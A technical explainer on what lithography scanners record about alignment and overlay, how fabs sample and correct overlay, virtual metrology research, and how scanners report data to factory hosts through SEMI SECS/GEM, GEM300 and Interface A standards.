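Alignment data show where the scanner found the wafer's marks before exposure. Each mark has an expected position, x and y, measured from the centre of the wafer. The scanner measures how far the mark is from there and fits a model to all the marks together. The basic linear model has six parameters:

Δx = Tx + Mx·x − Rx·y

Δy = Ty + My·y + Ry·x

Δx and Δy are the displacements at a given point. Tx and Ty are shifts of the whole wafer, Mx and My describe how much it has stretched or shrunk in each direction, and Rx and Ry are rotations. If the two rotations are equal, the whole grid has turned; if they differ, its axes are no longer at right angles.

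Very small parameters matter on a wafer 300 mm wide. Scaling of 0.02 parts per million moves a point 150 mm from the centre by 150 mm × 0.00000002 = 0.000003 mm, or 3 nanometres. A rotation of 0.02 microradians moves it by the same distance. That is about three times the overlay error ASML reports for its best immersion scanners. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million per degree Celsius, so a wafer less than a hundredth of a degree too warm would produce the same scaling error.

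Each mark gives one reading in x and one in y, so three marks are the minimum for six parameters. The NXT:2050i's 55 marks give 110 readings. The extra readings average out noise and show distortions that the linear model can't describe. But measuring more marks takes time. ASML's previous model measured 28 marks at 275 wafers an hour. Raaijmakers reports that at 295 wafers an hour there would have been time for only 20 if ASML had not sped up the measurements.

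Models have gained parameters as the number of measurements has grown. *Holistic lithography and metrology's importance in driving patterning fidelity* (van den Brink, 2016) lists a four-parameter alignment model in 1979, an eight-parameter one in 1986, and user-defined corrections with 20 parameters per field in 2007. Overlay shrank by about three orders of magnitude over 43 years.

Large models are harder to interpret. *Enhancing Parameters Tuning of Overlay Models with Ridge Regression* (2024) used a model with 161 parameters on altered data from a 300 mm fab. Such models are usually fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of squared errors. Many of the parameters overlapped so much in what they described that their individual values were unreliable. In x, 62 of the 161 crossed a commonly used threshold for severe overlap, and in y, 109 did. Ridge regression, which penalises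 large parameter values, reduced the error in y in all 12 layers, by 1.04 nanometres on average at the 99.7th percentile. In x, it was better in 8 of the 12 layers at that percentile, but least squares had the smaller maximum error in 9. Anyone reading fitted parameters from a log should therefore be cautious about giving each one a physical cause. The raw mark positions are safer evidence, if the scanner keeps them.

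The log may also contain more than one alignment result for a wafer. One function of Nikon's alignment method, EGA, runs several versions of the alignment in parallel, with different marks and conditions, so the fab can compare them. Another function averages several results and uses the average for the exposure. Anyone reading the log would need to know which result the scanner applied.

Overlay also depends on where the new pattern lands, so the fab measures it on product wafers with a separate metrology tool, usually after the track has developed the resist. Alignment data describe only the old layer and where the scanner planned to put the new one. Stage errors, a heated reticle or a damaged mark can cause poor overlay even when the alignment fit looked excellent.

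A scanner can measure overlay itself in a machine test. In ASML's test, a special reticle prints a seven-by-seven grid of marks in a field, then prints the grid again in a second layer. The scanner's alignment sensor reads both sets of marks. ASML typically exposed twelve wafers in three lots on the same scanner, and its best overlay results were 0.8 nanometres in one direction and 0.7 in the other. A file labelled "overlay" on a scanner may well come from a test like this. If so, it describes how the machine performed on test wafers, and the overlay of the customer's chips is in the metrology tool's records.

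### How many wafers does the fab measure?

The scanner measures alignment on every wafer, but the fab measures overlay on only some, often said to be 24%. That figure appears in Digital Engineering 24/7's *ASML Develops Predictive Metrology Technology for Semiconductor Manufacturing with Machine Learning* (2017), a customer story about ASML's use of MATLAB software. The article attributes the figure to "most manufacturers" without giving a source, and the summary of the research paper behind the story doesn't mention it.

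Other sources describe the same general pattern without giving a percentage. Lee, Han and colleagues, of the memory maker SK hynix and the metrology company KLA, write in *In-Cell Overlay Metrology By Using Optical Metrology Tool* that fabs typically measure every lot or nearly every lot after lithography. *Smart implant-layer overlay metrology to enable fab cycle time reduction* describes the same practice. Wang, Brinster and colleagues (2022) report in *Machine learning modeling using process context and exposure data for overlay prediction* that fabs measure only a few wafers in each lot because of the cost.

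So a fab can measure wafers from nearly all its lots and still leave most of its wafers unmeasured. The 24% figure would match measuring 6 wafers in each lot of 25. It may reflect one common sampling plan, although the article does not explain it. The figure is a plausible example from around 2017 but a poor basis for calculations about any particular fab, because the share measured depends on the layer, the product and how stable the process is.

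### The correction loop

Process control software uses the measured overlay to correct later lots, a practice called run-to-run control. It fits a model much like the one for alignment, calculates the error that the scanner could have removed, and updates the correction that the host sends to the scanner.

The software normally avoids reacting fully to one measurement, since part of any result is noise. Onto Innovation's *Practical Approaches to Photolithography R2R* (2017), a presentation from a maker of metrology tools and software, shows a common filter, the exponentially weighted moving average:

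new estimate = (1 − λ) × old estimate + λ × latest value

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and one example in the presentation uses 0.3. Suppose a lot ran with a shift correction of 2 nanometres, and measurements from the metrology tool showed that the pattern needed to move 1 nanometre further, so the ideal correction would have been 3 nanometres. With λ at 0.3, the software sets the next correction to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 2.3 nanometres. If the ideal value stays at 3, the following corrections are 2.51 and 2.66. A higher λ would bring the correction close to 3 sooner but would also make it follow more of the noise.

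Fabs control line width in a similar way, by adjusting the dose. The software needs a value for how much the line width changes per unit of dose, and this slope can drift. Onto Innovation describes control software that recalculates the slope after collecting enough new data.

Because of the loop, the dose and alignment settings for the same product will change slightly from lot to lot, so such a change does not mean that the fab has altered its process. The corrections also reveal some information about overlay. In the example, someone who knew that λ was 0.3 could divide the 0.3 nanometre rise in the correction by λ and recover the 1 nanometre error that the fab had measured, without seeing the overlay data. This would require the scanner to log the corrections and the fab to use such a simple filter, but it suggests that a fab that treats overlay as secret has some reason to protect its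 correction history too.

Feedback of this kind always arrives late, so lots that the scanner exposes before the metrology results come back use the old correction. It also applies the same correction to every wafer in a lot, and van den Brink noted in 2016 that differences between individual wafers were starting to matter for overlay. The presentation lists the steps in the loop's development: external feedback to the stepper in 1993, advanced process control in 2000, and a combination of feedback and feedforward in 2008. Feedforward means using measurements from before the exposure to correct the same wafer. Van den Brink expected the next step to be a move from feedback per batch to feedback per wafer, which would require cheaper measurements.

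Nikon's APC Communication option supports corrections at this level. The instructions reach the scanner through the Machine Controller, a computer between the scanner and the host. The option doesn't measure anything, so the fab needs a source of data on each wafer, such as a stand-alone alignment station like Nikon's Litho Booster or Canon's MS-001. The record of the corrections the fab ordered may be spread over the host, the Machine Controller and the scanner.

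### Predicting overlay from scanner data

Every wafer has alignment data but only a few have overlay data, so vendors and fabs have tried virtual metrology. They train a model on wafers that have both kinds of data, then use it to predict overlay on the rest. Studies of this method test how much the scanner's data reveal about the product.

In an early example from ASML and SK hynix, *Virtual overlay metrology for fault detection supported with integrated metrology*, Theeuwes, Kubis and colleagues (2015) trained a neural network to estimate overlay from known contributors to it, including measurements by the scanner. They used production overlay data from SK hynix. The fab would measure a few wafers in a lot, and the network would estimate a map of overlay errors for every wafer in the lot. Engineers could then check the unusual wafers on a separate metrology tool and catch more of those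 that needed rework.

Digital Engineering 24/7 describes how Emil Schmitt-Weaver, one of the paper's authors, built the model at ASML. Schmitt-Weaver collected alignment data from TWINSCAN scanners and overlay data for the same wafers from YieldStar, ASML's metrology tool, and then split the wafers into training and validation groups. The model was a NARX network, which predicts the next value in a series from earlier values and outside inputs, in this case the alignment data. Schmitt-Weaver used a Bayesian method to keep the network from fitting the training wafers too closely, then compared its predictions with the YieldStar measurements.

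The design is sound, but the public accounts leave out the most important results. Neither the article nor the paper's summary gives the number of wafers or the size of the prediction error. The article, which promotes the software, reports that the network found errors "that might otherwise have gone undetected". This is encouraging, but it is impossible to judge without knowing how many real errors the network missed and how many false alarms it raised.

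A later paper that Schmitt-Weaver co-wrote, *Smart overlay metrology pairing adaptive deep learning with the physics-based models* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2018), does give a figure. The study used physical models to turn height data from an ultraviolet level sensor into four inputs for a deep neural network. On wafers not used in training, the network reached an R² of up to 0.81 for overlay in the y direction. R² is the share of the variance that the predictions account for, so 19% of the variance remained, which is about 44% of the original standard deviation. If overlay varied with a standard deviation of 2 nanometres, the predictions would typically be off by about 0.9 nanometres. The 0.81 is the best result, so other cases were presumably worse.

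Height data can predict a sideways error, probably because a stressed or badly clamped wafer distorts both vertically and sideways, so its height map contains traces of its sideways distortion. Hwang and colleagues proposed using the predictions to choose which wafers the YieldStar tool should measure. This modest use seems right for the accuracy achieved. A prediction with nearly half the original spread left can pick out a suspicious wafer, but it would be risky to release a wafer on the prediction alone.

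Canon has worked on the same problem with Macronix, a Taiwanese memory maker. Their system, VMOM, learns the relation between overlay errors and process variables from the exposure machine. The companies developed the model with data from the production of 3D-NAND, a type of flash memory with many stacked layers, and evaluated its accuracy and its use in improving exposures. Canon's summary gives no sample size or error figure, so the results can't be compared with ASML's. The summary does show that Canon's machines record process variables that Canon considers informative about overlay.

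Other studies added data from outside the scanner. In *Towards fab cycle time reduction by machine learning-based overlay metrology* (2018), Hasibi, van Dijk and colleagues predicted overlay for implant layers, which define where a later machine will implant atoms into the silicon. Their inputs were the scanner's logs, the characteristic error patterns of individual machines, process data, and measured overlay from another implant layer on the same wafer. They tested the model on production data. Wang and colleagues also combined exposure data with process context, using a large dataset from a high-volume fab. They tested their method while the fab's process control was stable, which is the easier case because when the control software changes the corrections, it also changes the overlay that the model has to predict.

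Someone with only the exposure logs would therefore be at a disadvantage, because training the model requires measured overlay and some of the best inputs come from the fab's other systems. A vendor that received scanner data without metrology could still see unusual alignment or height maps, but would find it much harder to turn them into overlay errors in nanometres unless it had trained a model on similar wafers elsewhere.

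Outsiders also have trouble testing these methods. *An Augmented Regression Model for Tensors with Missing Values* (2020) describes a method for predicting overlay from a lithography machine's settings when most of the overlay measurements are missing. The study used 200 simulated wafers, partly because real data are proprietary, and tested cases with 80% and 90% of the values missing. The simulation followed a validated procedure but can contain only the sources of error that someone thought to include.

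*Spatial Virtual Metrology Prediction Using Multimodal Machine Data*, a patent application published in May 2026, describes a system that takes machine data from many positions on a wafer, maps them onto an evenly spaced grid and uses the result to predict overlay. A survey of the field in *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) lists the remaining difficulties: few measured wafers to learn from, processes that drift after training, and models that have to work on more than one machine. Measured wafers are few because fabs measure only a sample, which is the limitation virtual metrology is supposed to make up for. A fab that measured fewer wafers because it trusted the predictions would also have less data for detecting when they had become inaccurate.

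## How does a scanner report to the factory's host computer?

While a scanner works, it sends some of its data to the host in messages that follow SEMI standards. Most other machines in a fab follow the same standards, so the fab does not need a different kind of connection for each type of machine. Because the standards have to suit so many machines, they contain very little about lithography. They define the form of the messages, and the vendor and the fab decide most of the content.

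### Three layers of standards

Cimetrix, which sells software for connecting machines to hosts, compares the standards to a telephone call. A call needs a telephone system, a shared language and a subject, and SEMI has standards for the equivalent of each.

Two SEMI standards carry messages between the machine and the host without defining what the messages mean. SEMI E4, or SECS-I, uses a serial cable. SEMI E37, or HSMS, uses a network and TCP/IP, the protocols that also carry internet traffic. According to Sakamoto's *Introduction to SEMI's Communication Standards*, fabs rarely use E4 now, and almost all production lines use E37. The usual version of E37 connects one machine to one host. A fab that wants several programs to collect detailed data from a scanner can add a separate set of standards, Interface A.

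The scanner and the host exchange messages in a language called SECS-II, defined by the standard SEMI E5. It sorts messages into categories called streams, numbered from 1 to 127, and each stream contains messages called functions, numbered from 0 to 255. For example, the host sends S1F3 (stream 1, function 3) to request the current values of certain variables. An odd-numbered function opens an exchange and the next even number is the reply, so the scanner replies with S1F4.

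Each item in a message has a label giving its type and length, such as text or a two-byte integer. SEMI calls this format self-describing, but the labels describe only the form of the data. For example, a label identifies 24 as an integer, but not as the number of wafers exposed.

SEMI E30, or GEM (Generic Equipment Model), specifies which E5 messages a machine should use, in which situations, and what the machine should then do. The standard applies only to the machine. The host can start any of the exchanges in GEM at any time, and the machine must respond as the standard specifies.

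GEM covers about 80 messages, and most machines support only some of them. Cimetrix's *Introduction to the SEMI Standards* includes the form on which a vendor declares what its machine can do. The form lists eight fundamental requirements that every GEM machine should meet. The machine has to identify itself, for example, follow a defined set of processing states, notify the host of events and come with documentation of its interface. The form also lists 14 optional capabilities, including alarms, remote control, recipe transfer and reports that the host can configure. SEMI expects most chipmakers to require most of the capabilities that apply to a given type of machine.

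### What a machine can report

GEM uses a small set of terms for the data and commands that a machine and its host exchange. The definitions below mostly follow Cimetrix's *SECS/GEM Terminology*, which quotes the standards. The examples are illustrative and do not come from any vendor's manual.

| Term | Meaning | Possible example on a scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Status variable | A value that is always valid, so the host can read it at any time | Total wafers exposed since installation |
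| Data variable | A value that may be valid only when a particular event occurs | Wafers exposed in the lot that has just finished |
| Equipment constant | A setting that the host can read and change | The focus error at which the scanner flags a shot |
| Collection event | Something the machine can detect and tell the host about | A lot finishes |
| Report | A set of variables that the host receives together | Lot, reticle, job name and wafer count |
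| Alarm | Notice of an abnormal situation that may endanger people, the machine or the wafers | A cooling fault |
| Remote command | An instruction from the host for the machine to do something | Start or stop a job |

In GEM, "event" and "alarm" have narrower meanings than in the scanner's own logs. A GEM collection event is an event that the vendor has made available to the host. Cimetrix writes that a complex machine may offer thousands and a simple one only a few. A host that receives every collection event may therefore receive much less than the scanner's internal log contains.

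The host can collect values in three main ways. It can request them with a message such as S1F3. It can have the machine sample chosen status variables at regular intervals, which GEM calls trace data collection. Or it can have the machine send a report whenever a certain event occurs.

Regular sampling is too slow for much of the field-level data. According to Cimetrix, a GEM interface needs to be able to read data from most parts of a machine up to ten times a second. Nikon's fastest immersion scanner exposes about 7.5 fields a second, so ten readings a second would give one or two per field, far too few to calculate how much the stages vibrated during an exposure. The scanner itself would have to calculate a figure such as the moving standard deviation and make it available as a variable.

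### One report, message by message

Suppose a fab wants the scanner to report the lot, reticle, job name and number of wafers each time a lot finishes. An engineer looks up the numbers for these variables and the event in the scanner's manual, say 2101 to 2104 for the variables and 310 for the event. The engineer then chooses 5 as the report's number. Once the host and the scanner have established communication, they exchange eight messages.

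| Message | Sender | Illustrative content |
|---|---|---|
| S2F33 | Host | Define report 5 as variables 2101, 2102, 2103 and 2104 |
| S2F34 | Scanner | Definition accepted |
| S2F35 | Host | Link report 5 to event 310 |
| S2F36 | Scanner | Link accepted |
| S2F37 | Host | Enable event 310 |
| S2F38 | Scanner | Event enabled |
| S6F11 | Scanner | Event 310 has occurred; report 5 follows, with four values |
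| S6F12 | Host | Message received |

The first six messages set up the report, and the host does not have to repeat them for each lot. Afterwards, the scanner sends S6F11 whenever a lot finishes, and the host acknowledges it with S6F12. If the host makes a mistake in the set-up, such as using a variable number that does not exist, the scanner uses S2F34 to refuse the definition.

For the lot in the earlier example, in which the scanner rejected one of 25 wafers and exposed the other 24, report 5 might contain these values:

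| Variable number | Name in the manual | Value in the message |
|---|---|---|
| 2101 | Lot ID | LOT48213 |
| 2102 | Reticle ID | RX7-M2-B |
| 2103 | Job name | PROD7-METAL2 |
| 2104 | Wafers exposed | 24 |

S6F11 contains the event number, the report number and the four values, in the order that the host set with S2F33, but not the names in the middle column. Someone who recorded the network traffic after the set-up could probably guess that LOT48213 is a lot, but 24 could be the number of wafers loaded, exposed or meeting the specification. To be sure, they would need the report definition and the scanner's manual.

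When the fab returns the faulty wafer for its second exposure, the scanner sends another S6F11 with a count of 1. The two counts add up to the correct total of 25 wafer passes. But the reports, like the exposure logs, do not link the second pass to the first run unless the fab reused the lot name or added wafer IDs to the reports.

If the scanner has an event for each finished wafer, the fab could also link a report to that event. The host would then receive 24 messages for the first run instead of one, and could record when each wafer finished. One message about every twelve seconds is not much traffic for a modern network.

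A report can be correctly formatted and still contain a wrong value. Cimetrix describes a common fault in which a machine reports the wrong value for a variable because an event occurred twice in quick succession or several events share the variable. Scanners seem to be at some risk because consecutive lots can overlap. If the scanner has already loaded the next lot's name when it reports that the current lot has finished, the host could receive the correct count with the next lot's name. The host's acknowledgement, S6F12, would not reveal the mistake because it only confirms that the message arrived.

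The fab can also cause errors by linking a report to the wrong event. In the example, the host might link report 5 to the loading of a reticle as well as to the end of a lot. The number of wafers exposed has no valid value when a reticle is loaded, but the scanner might still send a value, perhaps one left over from the previous lot. SEMI's *Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)* (2026) reports that fabs have found many automation errors caused by hosts linking data variables to events where they were not valid. The machine does not treat this as a communication error, so the host receives old or meaningless data in a normal message.

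### What GEM300 makes visible

The message in the example describes the lot with only a name and a number. Fabs wanted more detail when they began moving to 300 mm wafers around 2000. A carrier full of these wafers is heavy, so the new fabs relied on automatic transport, and their hosts had to track exactly where each carrier was and what was in it. SEMI added a group of standards called GEM300, most of which each cover one kind of object and its possible states. They build on E30 and on E39, which defines a common way to read and change an object's attributes. Cimetrix writes that almost all 300 mm wafer-processing machines have to support GEM and the GEM300 standards.

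**E87** lets the host track a carrier at the machine's loading port and check its ID and its slot map, which shows which slots hold wafers. The machine must not process the wafers until both checks have passed.

A scanner's E87 data may contain much less than this, because wafers normally reach the scanner through the track. Nikon Precision lists a carrier opener for its scanners but restricts it to maintenance and tells customers to load wafers through the track. Its description of E87 support mentions only the reject carrier, which the scanner uses to unload abnormally processed wafers. The carrier that brought the lot would appear in the track's reports, so a fab needs data from both machines to connect an exposure to a carrier.

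**E40** covers process jobs. A process job specifies which recipe the machine should apply to which wafers, and can include settings that adjust the recipe. On a scanner, it is effectively an order to run a stored exposure job on particular wafers, so it is better evidence of production than the stored job, particularly if the host also kept the reports that the process job started and finished. Nikon Precision says the function's main purpose is to make sure each wafer gets the correct recipe, which avoids rework.

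**E94** covers control jobs, which group process jobs for the wafers in one or more carriers. For example, a fab might want to expose 20 wafers from a carrier with one recipe and the remaining five with another. The host could create two process jobs and put them in one control job. A machine that supports E94 must also support E40, but a machine can support E40 without E94.

**E90** is the standard for tracking individual wafers inside the machine. In the earlier example, the host could detect that 25 wafers entered the scanner but only 24 completed processing. SEMI has also extended E90 so that the fab can confirm each wafer's ID before processing. This would catch a wafer in the wrong position only if something reads the mark on the wafer itself, rather than the scanner repeating an ID from the track.

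**E109** covers reticles and the pods that carry them. Nikon Precision describes a function that tracks a reticle's state and its location within the scanner. A fab could combine these data with E90 data to find which wafers the scanner exposed while a given reticle was in use, even if the lot report left out the reticle. This would require accurate times in both sets of data and the right ID for the reticle.

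Three other standards in the group are less specific to one object. Under E116, a machine tracks whether it is working, idle or blocked, and reports the reason if it is blocked. Under E157, it reports the steps of a recipe as it carries them out. E148 covers the clock synchronisation described earlier.

E90 is probably the most useful of these standards for counting wafer passes, and E87 the least. E116 data would help check the count, because a scanner that was idle all night should not have exposed any wafers. None of these standards gives the host a field's dose or focus error. The vendor can add such data as its own variables, but the GEM300 standards do not require it.

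### Which scanners support the standards

The clearest published evidence comes from Nikon Precision, which lists a GEM Online Control System for three older dry scanners, the S305B, S306C and S307E. The software lets a customer's host computer automate and control the scanner, and it supports SEMI standards E4, E5, E30 and E37. Nikon lists separate functions for E40, E87, E90 and E109 for the same three models.

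Nikon Precision's eight immersion scanners and four newer dry ones, from the S308F to the S322F, use a different package called OCSW. It combines the functions for process jobs, wafers, carriers and reticles. The description of OCSW does not mention E5 or E30, but GEM300 requires both.

It does not mention E94 either, possibly because E94 control jobs organise work by carrier, and the carriers are at the track. Or OCSW may support E94 even though Nikon Precision did not list it.

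These are options that a fab can buy, so a particular scanner may not have them. A fab that makes chips in volume would have little reason to leave them out, since its operators would then have to enter jobs by hand, but a laboratory might well do without them.

Canon (2020) lists "GEM-compliant online software" as an option for all six steppers and both scanners in its brochure. This is good evidence that the machines support E30, but it does not show which GEM300 standards they support.

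The public evidence for ASML is older and comes from sellers of used machines. A configuration sheet for a 193-nanometre ASML scanner (HGP Auction, 2006) lists a reader for 24-character barcodes and an option called SECS Remote Stepper Control, described as "Auto Downloading of Jobs". This shows that a host could send exposure jobs to the machine using SECS messages, but not what the machine reported back or whether it complied with GEM.

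Moov's *ASML TWINSCAN XT:1400E*, a reseller's page for a scanner built in 2005, lists many options but not SECS or GEM. The absence of SECS is weak evidence that the scanner lacked it, because ASML may have included it as standard by then. The page also lists "Equipment Constants" as an option that the machine lacks. The phrase may refer to the GEM term, in which case the host could not change the scanner's settings through these constants, but the page does not explain it.

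Judging by how fabs buy equipment, ASML's current scanners almost certainly support GEM and most of GEM300. Cimetrix writes that fabs do not accept a machine for production until it passes tests of compliance with the SEMI standards, and the largest fabs are very unlikely to make an exception for machines so central to their production lines. This does not show which variables ASML offers.

### What the vendor and the fab decide

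SEMI allows a vendor to add its own messages, events, alarms, commands and variables, as long as they do not conflict with GEM, and gives steppers as an example of machines that may need them. The standards define some variables, including the machine's model, software version and serial number, and the GEM300 standards require further events and variables for the objects they cover. But a scanner can comply with GEM whether it reports the focus error of every field or of none.

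A scanner's GEM manual should list the numbers and meanings of its variables, events and alarms, the commands it accepts, and the optional capabilities it supports. Documentation is one of GEM's fundamental requirements, so every compliant machine should have such a manual. Usually, only customers and the companies that write software for those customers receive the manuals for scanners.

Some makers of other machines publish their interface documentation. Nanotronics' *SECS/GEM API Reference* covers a wafer inspection tool, and explains that the tool handles only a small subset of the commands that SECS/GEM defines, such as starting jobs remotely. A scanner's interface is certainly much larger, but the name of the standard on a product sheet still does not show how much of it the machine supports.

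Someone who wanted to count wafer passes from GEM data could learn a lot from a scanner's manual without seeing any production data. The most useful entries would be the event for a finished wafer, the variables that are valid when that event occurs, and the definition of each wafer counter. The manual should also show whether the scanner provides any values for individual fields.

The host can miscount jobs if it and the scanner define a finished job differently. Nikon's Dynamic Job Sequence function, for example, runs several smaller jobs as one. If the scanner sends only one event, when the whole sequence ends, a host that counts finished jobs will record one job instead of several.

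A manual can also be wrong. Cimetrix lists documentation among the areas where vendors have historically had trouble, and describes mismatches between the manual and the machine. The host can check part of the manual by querying the machine. For example, the machine replies to an S1F23 message with a list of its collection events and the data variables that are valid with each one. The E172 standard covers a version of the data dictionary that software can read.

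In May 2026, SEMI's North American committee worked on a change to E172 that would make it easier to tell standard variables from a vendor's own. PDF Solutions' *North America Information Control Committee Spring 2026 Update* (2026), written by a co-chair of the committee, reports that the change reserves one field for SEMI-defined names and adds another for custom descriptions. The change went to another vote to settle technical details. Software could then recognise a standard variable whatever number the vendor gave it, which could help anyone comparing machines from different vendors.

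The fab then decides how much of the available data to collect. The host in the example received four variables because an engineer chose them. The engineer could have left out the reticle, or had the host disable the event report with S2F37, and the scanner would still have complied with GEM. A gap in the host's records is therefore weak evidence that the scanner was idle. The scanner's own log may include a record of the lot, because turning off a report to the host does not normally stop the scanner's own logging.

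A broken connection can also leave a gap in the host's records. GEM includes an capability called spooling, which lets the machine store messages while it cannot reach the host and send them later. But spooling is optional, and the machine has limited room for messages. After a long interruption, the fab might have to fill the gap from the scanner's log.

Relying on host messages alone to check a fab's output would be unwise, because the fab chooses which reports the scanner sends, operates the computer that receives them and can delete them afterwards. The scanner's own counters and exposure logs would be a useful check on these messages, as they would be on the MES log.

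### Current revisions and the changes proposed in 2026

The current revisions are E5-0725 and E30-0725 (0725 means July 2025). SEMI first published E5 in 1982 and E30 in 1993, and still revises both often, with four revisions of E30 between February 2024 and July 2025. A SEMI overview page lists E5-0622 and E30-0423, which are out of date. A scanner in a fab may follow a much older revision, because it gains new features only if the vendor adds them to its software and the fab installs the update. The GEM manual should state which revision applies.

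Proposal 7489, from 2026, would change both standards to deal with reports that contain invalid data variables. A machine can now list which variables are valid with which events, but it does not have to check the host's links against that list. Under the proposal, the machine could accept a link and include a warning in S2F36 that one or more variables do not belong with the event. In the earlier example, the engineer who linked the wafer count to the loading of a reticle would find out about the mistake during set-up instead of after the fab had collected weeks of bad data. A suggested setting would turn the warning on or off, so a fab could keep its existing reports.

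The committee authorised a ballot on this change in May (SEMI, 2026). Voting was due to run from 19 August to 18 September, and the committee was due to consider the result in October. After the committee approves a change, SEMI must still check whether the vote followed its procedures before publishing a new revision.

E37 does not encrypt messages or require the machine and the host to prove their identities, so fabs have to protect the connection in other ways, such as by isolating the network. Someone with access to an unprotected network could read the lot and reticle names in an S6F11 message, or perhaps alter the wafer count on its way to the host. A proposed standard, Secure-HSMS, would add TLS, the encryption used for web pages.

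The first version failed in February 2026. SEMI's *Information & Control North America TC Chapter Meeting Summary and Minutes* (2026) records Yokogawa Electric's objection that the draft did not clearly specify how machines and hosts should check each other's certificates, so products from different companies might not work together or might be less secure than intended. The committee agreed with the objection by 12 votes to none.

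A second version failed in May because of what PDF Solutions describes as a minor procedural issue. By then, the group largely agreed on the technical approach but was still debating how machines should handle errors when authentication fails. The committee authorised a third version for the same voting period as the change to E5 and E30.

Encryption would protect a report between the scanner and the host, but the host would have to decrypt the report to use it. A fab could then change the wafer count, so an outsider would need some other way to check the stored record, such as a signature that the scanner attached to the data itself.

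## What does Interface A add to the host connection?

Fabs wanted a second channel because the host link is hard to change. The SECS/GEM link that reports data also starts jobs and transfers recipes, so a mistake in it can stop production. According to Cimetrix's *EDA/Interface A Overview*, fabs restricted changes to the link, and changing which data it collected took weeks or months. An engineer who suspected a fault might have to wait that long for the readings to confirm it.

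The host link was also too slow for some purposes. Cimetrix writes that regular sampling through GEM typically reached one reading a second, but elsewhere it expects a GEM interface to manage ten, so many machines presumably fell short. Most events marked only the movement of a wafer or the start and end of a recipe. These data were enough to track wafers and check a lot for faults after it had finished. But fabs increasingly wanted to catch faults while a wafer was still in the machine, and to correct settings for each wafer instead of each lot. They asked for at least ten readings a second around the steps of a recipe, and 100 a second for the parameters that change fastest.

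A GEM link usually has only one client, the host. If a fault-detection program and a maintenance program both needed data, the fab had to build software to share it between them. The alternatives were custom interfaces or each vendor's own data system, and both were expensive.

SEMI released the Equipment Data Acquisition (EDA) standards, also called Interface A, in 2005. They run alongside SECS/GEM rather than replacing it. SEMI (2025) contrasts this arrangement with other industries, many of which have tried to put commands and data into a single protocol.

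### Connecting and finding the data

A program that collects data through Interface A, called a client, must open a session under SEMI E132 before it can read anything. The client sends the scanner an ID and encrypted keys, and the scanner checks whether the fab has allowed that client to connect. An access control list then limits what the client can do. The fab can define roles such as operator, technician and engineer, and give each client one or more of them. For example, the fab could give a process engineer full rights but prevent outside suppliers from running their own data collection plans (Semiconductor Digest, *Improving fab productivity with new standards for equipment data acquisition*, 2007). The fab can also limit the number of sessions.

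These controls may be weaker in practice than the standard specifies. E132 uses certificates to prove a client's identity, but certificates work only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web protocol HTTP. Cimetrix wrote in 2020 that most installations used plain HTTP, presumably because factory networks are generally secure and certificates take extra work to manage. The access list still applies over HTTP, but one client could probably pose as another by using the other's ID.

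Once connected, the client can request a description of the machine's parts, which SEMI E120 arranges in a tree. Cimetrix gives the example of an invented machine that resembles a very simple track. Its coater and hotplate are "modules" because they process wafers, while its loading ports and robot arm, which only hold or move wafers, are "subsystems". The heated plate under the wafer is a "material location", and the temperature controller is an "I/O device". On a scanner, the exposure unit would presumably be a module, the wafer handler a subsystem, the two wafer tables material locations, and the laser's energy sensor an I/O device. The tree also lists hardware models and revisions, and software versions.

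SEMI E125 attaches the available data to this tree. The client can read each parameter's description, unit and data type, and can list the machine's events and exceptions (the Interface A term for alarms, errors and warnings). The earlier GEM report gave the number 24 without a name, so the engineer needed the scanner's manual to interpret it. An Interface A client could look up the parameter and find that it belongs to the exposure module and counts the wafers exposed in the current lot.

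The lookup returns only the vendor's description, which may not explain how the scanner counts a half-exposed wafer. A client can also find out when the vendor last changed the list of data and ask the machine to notify it of further changes. This would help a fab notice that a software update had added or removed a parameter.

### A data collection plan for a scanner

A client that needs one value can request it directly. For regular collection under SEMI E134, the client sends the machine a data collection plan, which can combine event requests, exception requests and traces. A trace samples chosen parameters at a fixed rate. The plan below is an illustrative example, not one from a vendor's manual.

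| Request | When the scanner reports | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Exposure of a wafer ends | Lot ID, wafer ID, reticle ID, job name, total wafers exposed |
| Exception | The alarm for failed wafer alignment starts or clears | Whatever data the vendor attached to the alarm |
| Trace | Ten times a second, from the start of a wafer's exposure to the end | Focus error |

The client chooses the data for the event and the trace, but the vendor fixes the data that come with an exception. After sending the plan, the client has to activate it, and the scanner then reports until a client deactivates the plan.

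If exposing a wafer takes 11 seconds, the number of readings in the trace is:

samples = rate × duration = 10 × 11 = 110

There would be 111 if the scanner took a reading at both the first and the last instant. For the lot in the earlier example, with one wafer rejected at alignment and one exposed again after rework, the plan would produce these data:

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed | 24 | 1 |
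| End-of-wafer reports | 24 | 1 |
| Alarm reports | 2 (start and clear) | 0 |
| Focus readings | 2,640 | 110 |

The rejected wafer adds no focus readings, because its exposure never started and so neither did the trace.

Cimetrix presents start and stop conditions as a way to avoid collecting data that nobody needs. On a busy scanner, they would reduce the data only slightly. A trace taking ten readings a second would collect 864,000 readings if it ran all day. It would collect 778,800, or about 90% as many, if it ran only during exposures and the scanner processed 7,080 wafers a day. The greater benefit is that each group of readings clearly belongs to one wafer, so nobody has to match them by time stamp afterwards, as Liu did with ASML's event logs.

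A newer version of the standard lets the client narrow the trace further by comparing a parameter with a value. For example, the trace could start only if the set dose is above 30 mJ/cm². This would cut the data much more, since a scanner prints many layers and an engineer may care about only one.

The trace in the example is a poor way to study individual fields. At ten readings a second, it gives only about one reading per field, as sampling through GEM does. Even 100 readings a second would give only about 11 per field and one while a given point is under the slit, so the scanner would still have to calculate the moving average and moving standard deviation itself.

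If the scanner has an event for the end of each field, an event request would work better. The client would receive 96 reports per wafer, each with the scanner's own summary of the field. As with GEM, the vendor decides which events and parameters to offer, and clients choose among them.

The scanner sends each report as the data become available, or stores reports and sends them in batches if the client has set a buffering interval. Cimetrix writes that batching allows much more data through, presumably because there are fewer messages to handle. The client does not acknowledge reports in either case, whereas the host in the GEM example acknowledged every one. A client that counts wafers this way should therefore check for missing reports. The example plan includes a running total for this purpose. If the total rises by two between consecutive reports, one report is missing.

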